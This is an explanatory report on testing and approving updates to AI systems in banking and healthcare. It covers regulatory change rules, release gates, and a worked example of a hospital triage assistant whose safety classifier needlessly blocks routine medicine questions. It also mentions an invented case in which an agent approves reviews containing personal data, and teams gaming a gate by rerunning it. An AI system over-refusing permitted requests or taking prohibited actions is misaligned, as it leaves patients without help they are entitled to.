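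A bank may not need identical text. For an audit, it has to show what the system told a customer and on what basis, and a stored record shows this even if the system would answer differently today. Khatchadourian and Franco keep such records, with the prompt, settings and sources for every run. They also measure "factual drift", which counts two answers as different if they cite different documents or if a number differs by more than 5%. This reflects a bank's risk better than a measure of wording changes would.

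Replaying one request also can't show whether two customers with nearly the same finances get the same credit decision. To test that, the bank has to vary details that shouldn't matter and check that the decision stays the same.

### Changes to medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device seek approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then introduce each described change without a new submission, but only if it follows the plan exactly, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out.

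A vendor's change to a general model could fit such a plan if the device maker knew about it beforehand and could delay it until its own tests were complete. Moving from one fixed model ID to the next might qualify. An unannounced update to the vendor's safety classifier couldn't, because patients would be using the new version before the device maker had tested it.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper recognises that a device can change when a developer updates its underlying model. The FDA is considering options that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical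 Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the paper also covers how outside models affect refusals, content policies and version control, so its scope includes changes to an alignment layer.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the device maker would remain responsible for evaluating the finished device, and that the FDA has asked how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to a vendor's updates. Model developers could also file confidential information for the agency to consult. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

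FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not yet binding. It describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and comments closed on 19 October 2026. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market at the time used generative AI in a regulated way.

Existing quality rules don't fill the gap completely. The discussion paper *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that they require a maker to verify a device again when its design changes, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct design change. Its suggestions include periodic retesting and having clinicians review samples of real use.

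### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a later change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

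These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The definition depends on the effect of the change, regardless of who makes it. A vendor's unplanned classifier update would therefore count if it made a triage product too inaccurate to comply, but not if it flipped hundreds of answers while leaving the product compliant and its purpose unchanged. The company that provides the triage product would normally have to reassess it, because the vendor of the general model didn't put that product on the market.

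That company can't tell which case it is in unless it hears about the update and has test results from before and after it. The Act requires the company to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A useful agreement would include advance notice of classifier changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available.

### Published release gates

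A release gate is a set of tests that a version must pass before it reaches users. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, starts from six kinds of risk:

- factual errors and omissions;
- harmful or out-of-scope advice;
- breaches of privacy or security;
- bias;
- instability under change;
- deliberate misuse.

Zhou maps each one to particular tests of the filters, the software that directs the model, or the whole product. The framework helps users find gaps in their testing, so a hospital that tested only for wrong doses, for example, would notice that it had no test for a vendor's update. Zhou built the framework from earlier research and experience with an assistant for clinical research staff, so it comes without evidence that it catches more regressions than other approaches.

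In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) followed one gate through 38 test runs over more than 20 internal releases of a marketing assistant. A build moved forward if it succeeded on at least 80% of tasks, kept track of context in 90% of research conversations, passed 95% of safety tests, cited evidence in 80% of the answers that needed it, and responded within 15 seconds in 95% of cases. The gate rejected a build if any result fell below 70% of its threshold, and engineers reviewed the remaining builds.

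The gate rejected two builds, both of which had largely stopped citing evidence. These were the worst failures in the study, and without the threshold for citing evidence, the gate would have promoted them on their task success and safety scores.

These thresholds would be too loose for a hospital. The assistant normally succeeded on 92% to 95% of tasks, so a new build could score 12 points lower and still pass. Because the gate compares each build with a fixed standard rather than the previous version, it is good at stopping broken builds but poor at detecting moderate regressions. A build can also pass despite failing one in 20 safety tests.

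Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a much stricter test for safety rules. Testers run each case three to five times, and every run of every case must pass. Song reasons that an agent that takes a prohibited action in one trial out of five would also take it in real use. In an invented example, a prompt edit raises an agent's overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5% but also makes it approve three product reviews that contain personal data. Song's rule would block this edit, which a gate based on the overall pass rate would allow.

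The rule is much weaker against failures that happen only occasionally.

| How often the prompt really fails | Chance of passing three trials | Chance of passing five trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% |
| 2% | 94% | 90% |

A prompt that fails 2% of the time will pass all five of five trials about 90% of the time. If 1,000 patients a day send it, about 20 will get a failed response. Testers would need to run it 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

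The same rule is hard to pass with a large test set. Suppose a system has 200 safety cases and fails each one once in 1,000 runs. Running each case five times makes 1,000 runs, and the chance that all of them pass is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A team could improve its chances by deleting cases or by rerunning the gate until the system passed. With three attempts, it would pass at least once about 75% of the time. The rule therefore works best as a quick screen for prompts that fail often, alongside a separate limit on the failure rate.

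### A worked example: updating a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital group runs an assistant that reads patients' messages and recommends emergency care, an appointment or self-care. It receives 3,000 messages a day, about 300 of them from people who need emergency care. Nurses check every recommendation within an hour. A safety classifier blocks messages that appear to seek ways of causing harm, and blocked messages never reach the nurses. The classifier also blocks 9.5% of routine questions, mostly about medicines, so the supplier has retrained it and will keep the old version available for 60 days. All these figures are invented.

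The hospital records everything that could affect an answer: the model ID, the system prompt, the classifier version, the routing rules and fallback model, the temperature, the guidelines the assistant consults and the type of account. It also records the judge and its instructions, which it fixes in advance because, as SURE showed, a different judge can reverse the decision. Song calls such a list a release manifest and treats the whole list as the unit of rollback. Restoring only the old classifier alongside a newer prompt would create a third version that nobody had tested.

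**Choosing the cases.** The frozen test set contains 2,500 emergencies, 1,000 routine questions and 400 requests that the assistant should decline. If about 3% of outcomes on emergencies flip between runs, an equally good version needs roughly

$$N = 0.03\times\left(\frac{2.8}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}350$$

cases for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 percentage point. Testers send the cases through the product in the form that patients use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives a reason for this. It kept the clinical facts of 60 triage cases the same while varying the wording and the required form of the answer, and the measured failure rate depended partly on that format.

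**Weighting errors and setting limits.** Abbas and colleagues divide failures into those that people can reasonably price and those too severe to trade off. The hospital prices a blocked routine question at £10, the cost of a call to a nurse, and an unnecessary emergency visit at £200. It doesn't price the worst failure, in which the assistant blocks someone who needs emergency care and doesn't direct them to help. The limit for this failure is 1 in 500, and the hospital can show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit if the failure occurs at most once in 2,500 cases. For the other failures, clinicians choose the largest increase they would accept.

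To measure the baseline and the change, the hospital runs each version twice on every case, alternating between the versions. The table compares the first run of each version.

| Failure | Old version | New version | 95% interval for the change, in points | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient told to wait | 3.1% | 2.9% | −0.9 to +0.5 | Below +1 |
| Emergency patient blocked without direction to help | 0 cases | 1 case | Not applicable | At most 1 case |
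| Routine question blocked | 9.5% | 3.5% | −7.8 to −4.2 | Below +2 |
| Routine patient sent to emergency care | 2.0% | 2.2% | −0.6 to +1.0 | Below +2 |
| Prohibited request answered | 1.5% | 2.0% | −0.7 to +1.7 | Below +3 |

Comparing each version's first and second runs shows how much of this is noise. For emergency patients told to wait, 75 outcomes flipped between versions and about 70 flipped between runs of the same version. The update hardly affects this advice, as we would expect from a change to the classifier alone. For blocked routine questions, 84 outcomes flipped between versions but only 18 between runs of the same version.

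Of those 84 flips, 72 were fixes and 12 were new failures. Chance would produce about nine flips in each direction, so the hospital should expect about three of the new failures to be real. It reruns the 12 questions 20 times on each version and finds three, all about children's medicines, that the new classifier nearly always blocks.

For every 10,000 routine questions, the update avoids 600 blocks, which saves £6,000, and adds 20 unnecessary emergency visits, which cost £4,000. It removes 30 errors for each one it adds, but saves only one and a half times as much money as it costs. If unnecessary emergency visits rose by a full percentage point, the top of the interval, they would cost £20,000 and the update would lose money. The hospital decides to monitor the rate of these visits closely after release.

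**Testing fresh cases.** After the update passes every limit on the frozen set, the hospital tests both versions on 1,500 emergency messages from the past month, with names removed. The new version blocks nine without directing the sender to help, compared with one for the old version. Eight of the nine come from parents whose child has swallowed something dangerous. The frozen set contains few such messages because the hospital compiled it before it opened the assistant to parents.

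Nine in 1,500 is three times the limit, so the hospital holds back the update even though most patients would benefit from it. Retraining the classifier again could take weeks, so the hospital instead changes its own software to show the emergency number whenever a message is blocked and send the message to a nurse.

As Pan and colleagues advise, the hospital retests whatever the change affects. It uses 1,500 new emergency messages because its engineers have already studied the earlier ones, and the updated system directs the patient to help in every case. The update passes narrowly, since showing that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 500 takes at least 1,497 cases without a failure. Because the hospital has now tested two candidates, the chance of approving an unacceptable one could be as high as 10% instead of 5%, even with fresh cases.

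McKinney and colleagues rank evidence from weakest to strongest, starting with tests on past cases, then silent use, then a randomised comparison with routine care. In silent use, the new version answers copies of live messages while patients see only the old version's replies. Lenz lists this method, under the name "shadow deployment", among the FDA's possible ways of confirming that a device works in practice.

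The hospital follows a similar order. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least one emergency patient blocked without being directed to help, if the true rate is 1 in 500.

| Stage | Length | Emergencies handled by the new version | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent use on all messages | 1 week | 2,100 | 99% |
| 5% of patients | 1 week | 105 | 19% |
| 25% of patients | 2 weeks | 1,050 | 88% |

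Silent use is much better than the 5% live stage at finding rare failures, and it puts no patient at risk. But it can't show how patients react to the new version, because they are still replying to the old one. The live stage can show this, and it would also quickly expose a large fault, such as a broken link to the nurses' queue.

The hospital randomly assigns each patient to one version of the assistant and keeps them on it. The two groups use the assistant during the same weeks, so a flu outbreak or a change in the underlying model would affect both.

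Before the first live stage, the hospital decides to end the release if the system is confirmed to have blocked even one emergency patient without directing them to help. It also practices switching back quickly to the complete old configuration. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025. At the rate found in the first fresh sample, a delay that long after full release would leave about two emergency patients without direction to help.

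The old classifier is available for 60 days. After that, if the hospital needs to roll back, it has to turn the assistant off and send everyone to the nurses' phone line, which needs enough staff to take the calls. A hospital whose supplier changes the classifier without notice has only this option from the start.

### The objection that frozen test sets wear out

As the parents' messages show, a frozen test set can become outdated because it covers the patients, diseases and products of the time it was compiled. Its other weakness is that developers learn to pass it. If a team tries 20 system prompt edits that have no effect and keeps the one with the best score, chance alone will make that edit look better than the original by about 1.9 standard errors on average. McKinney and colleagues also warn that a published benchmark may end up in a model's training data.

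Song proposes restricting access to part of the test set so that nobody can adjust prompts to suit it. If an engineer inspects a restricted case to fix a fault, the case moves to the ordinary regression tests and a new one replaces it. This protects against tuning by the hospital's own engineers, but a hospital that tests a commercial model still has to send the test prompts to the vendor. Its contract should therefore bar the vendor from training on them.

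Maiorano keeps adding questions from real use and recent failures to the question bank, which grew from 59 to 133 scenarios during the study. The success rate fell as the questions became harder, so scores from the beginning and end of the study don't show whether the assistant improved. Song avoids this problem by rerunning the old version whenever the test set changes, which works only while the old version is still available.

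Both also turn past failures into permanent tests. This is a good way to stop old faults from returning, but a test set full of past failures no longer resembles normal traffic, so its failure rate is a poor guide to what an average patient will experience.

The objection is a good reason to add new cases to a frozen set, but not to drop the frozen set. Without unchanged cases, the hospital can't tell whether the assistant still gives the answers it gave a year ago, but it also needs new cases to tell whether the assistant can handle this month's patients. New cases take a lot of work because clinicians have to agree on the right answer to each. If two nurses each spent two minutes on every message, labelling the 1,500 in the example would take 100 hours of work, and the hospital would have to repeat that for every update it took seriously.
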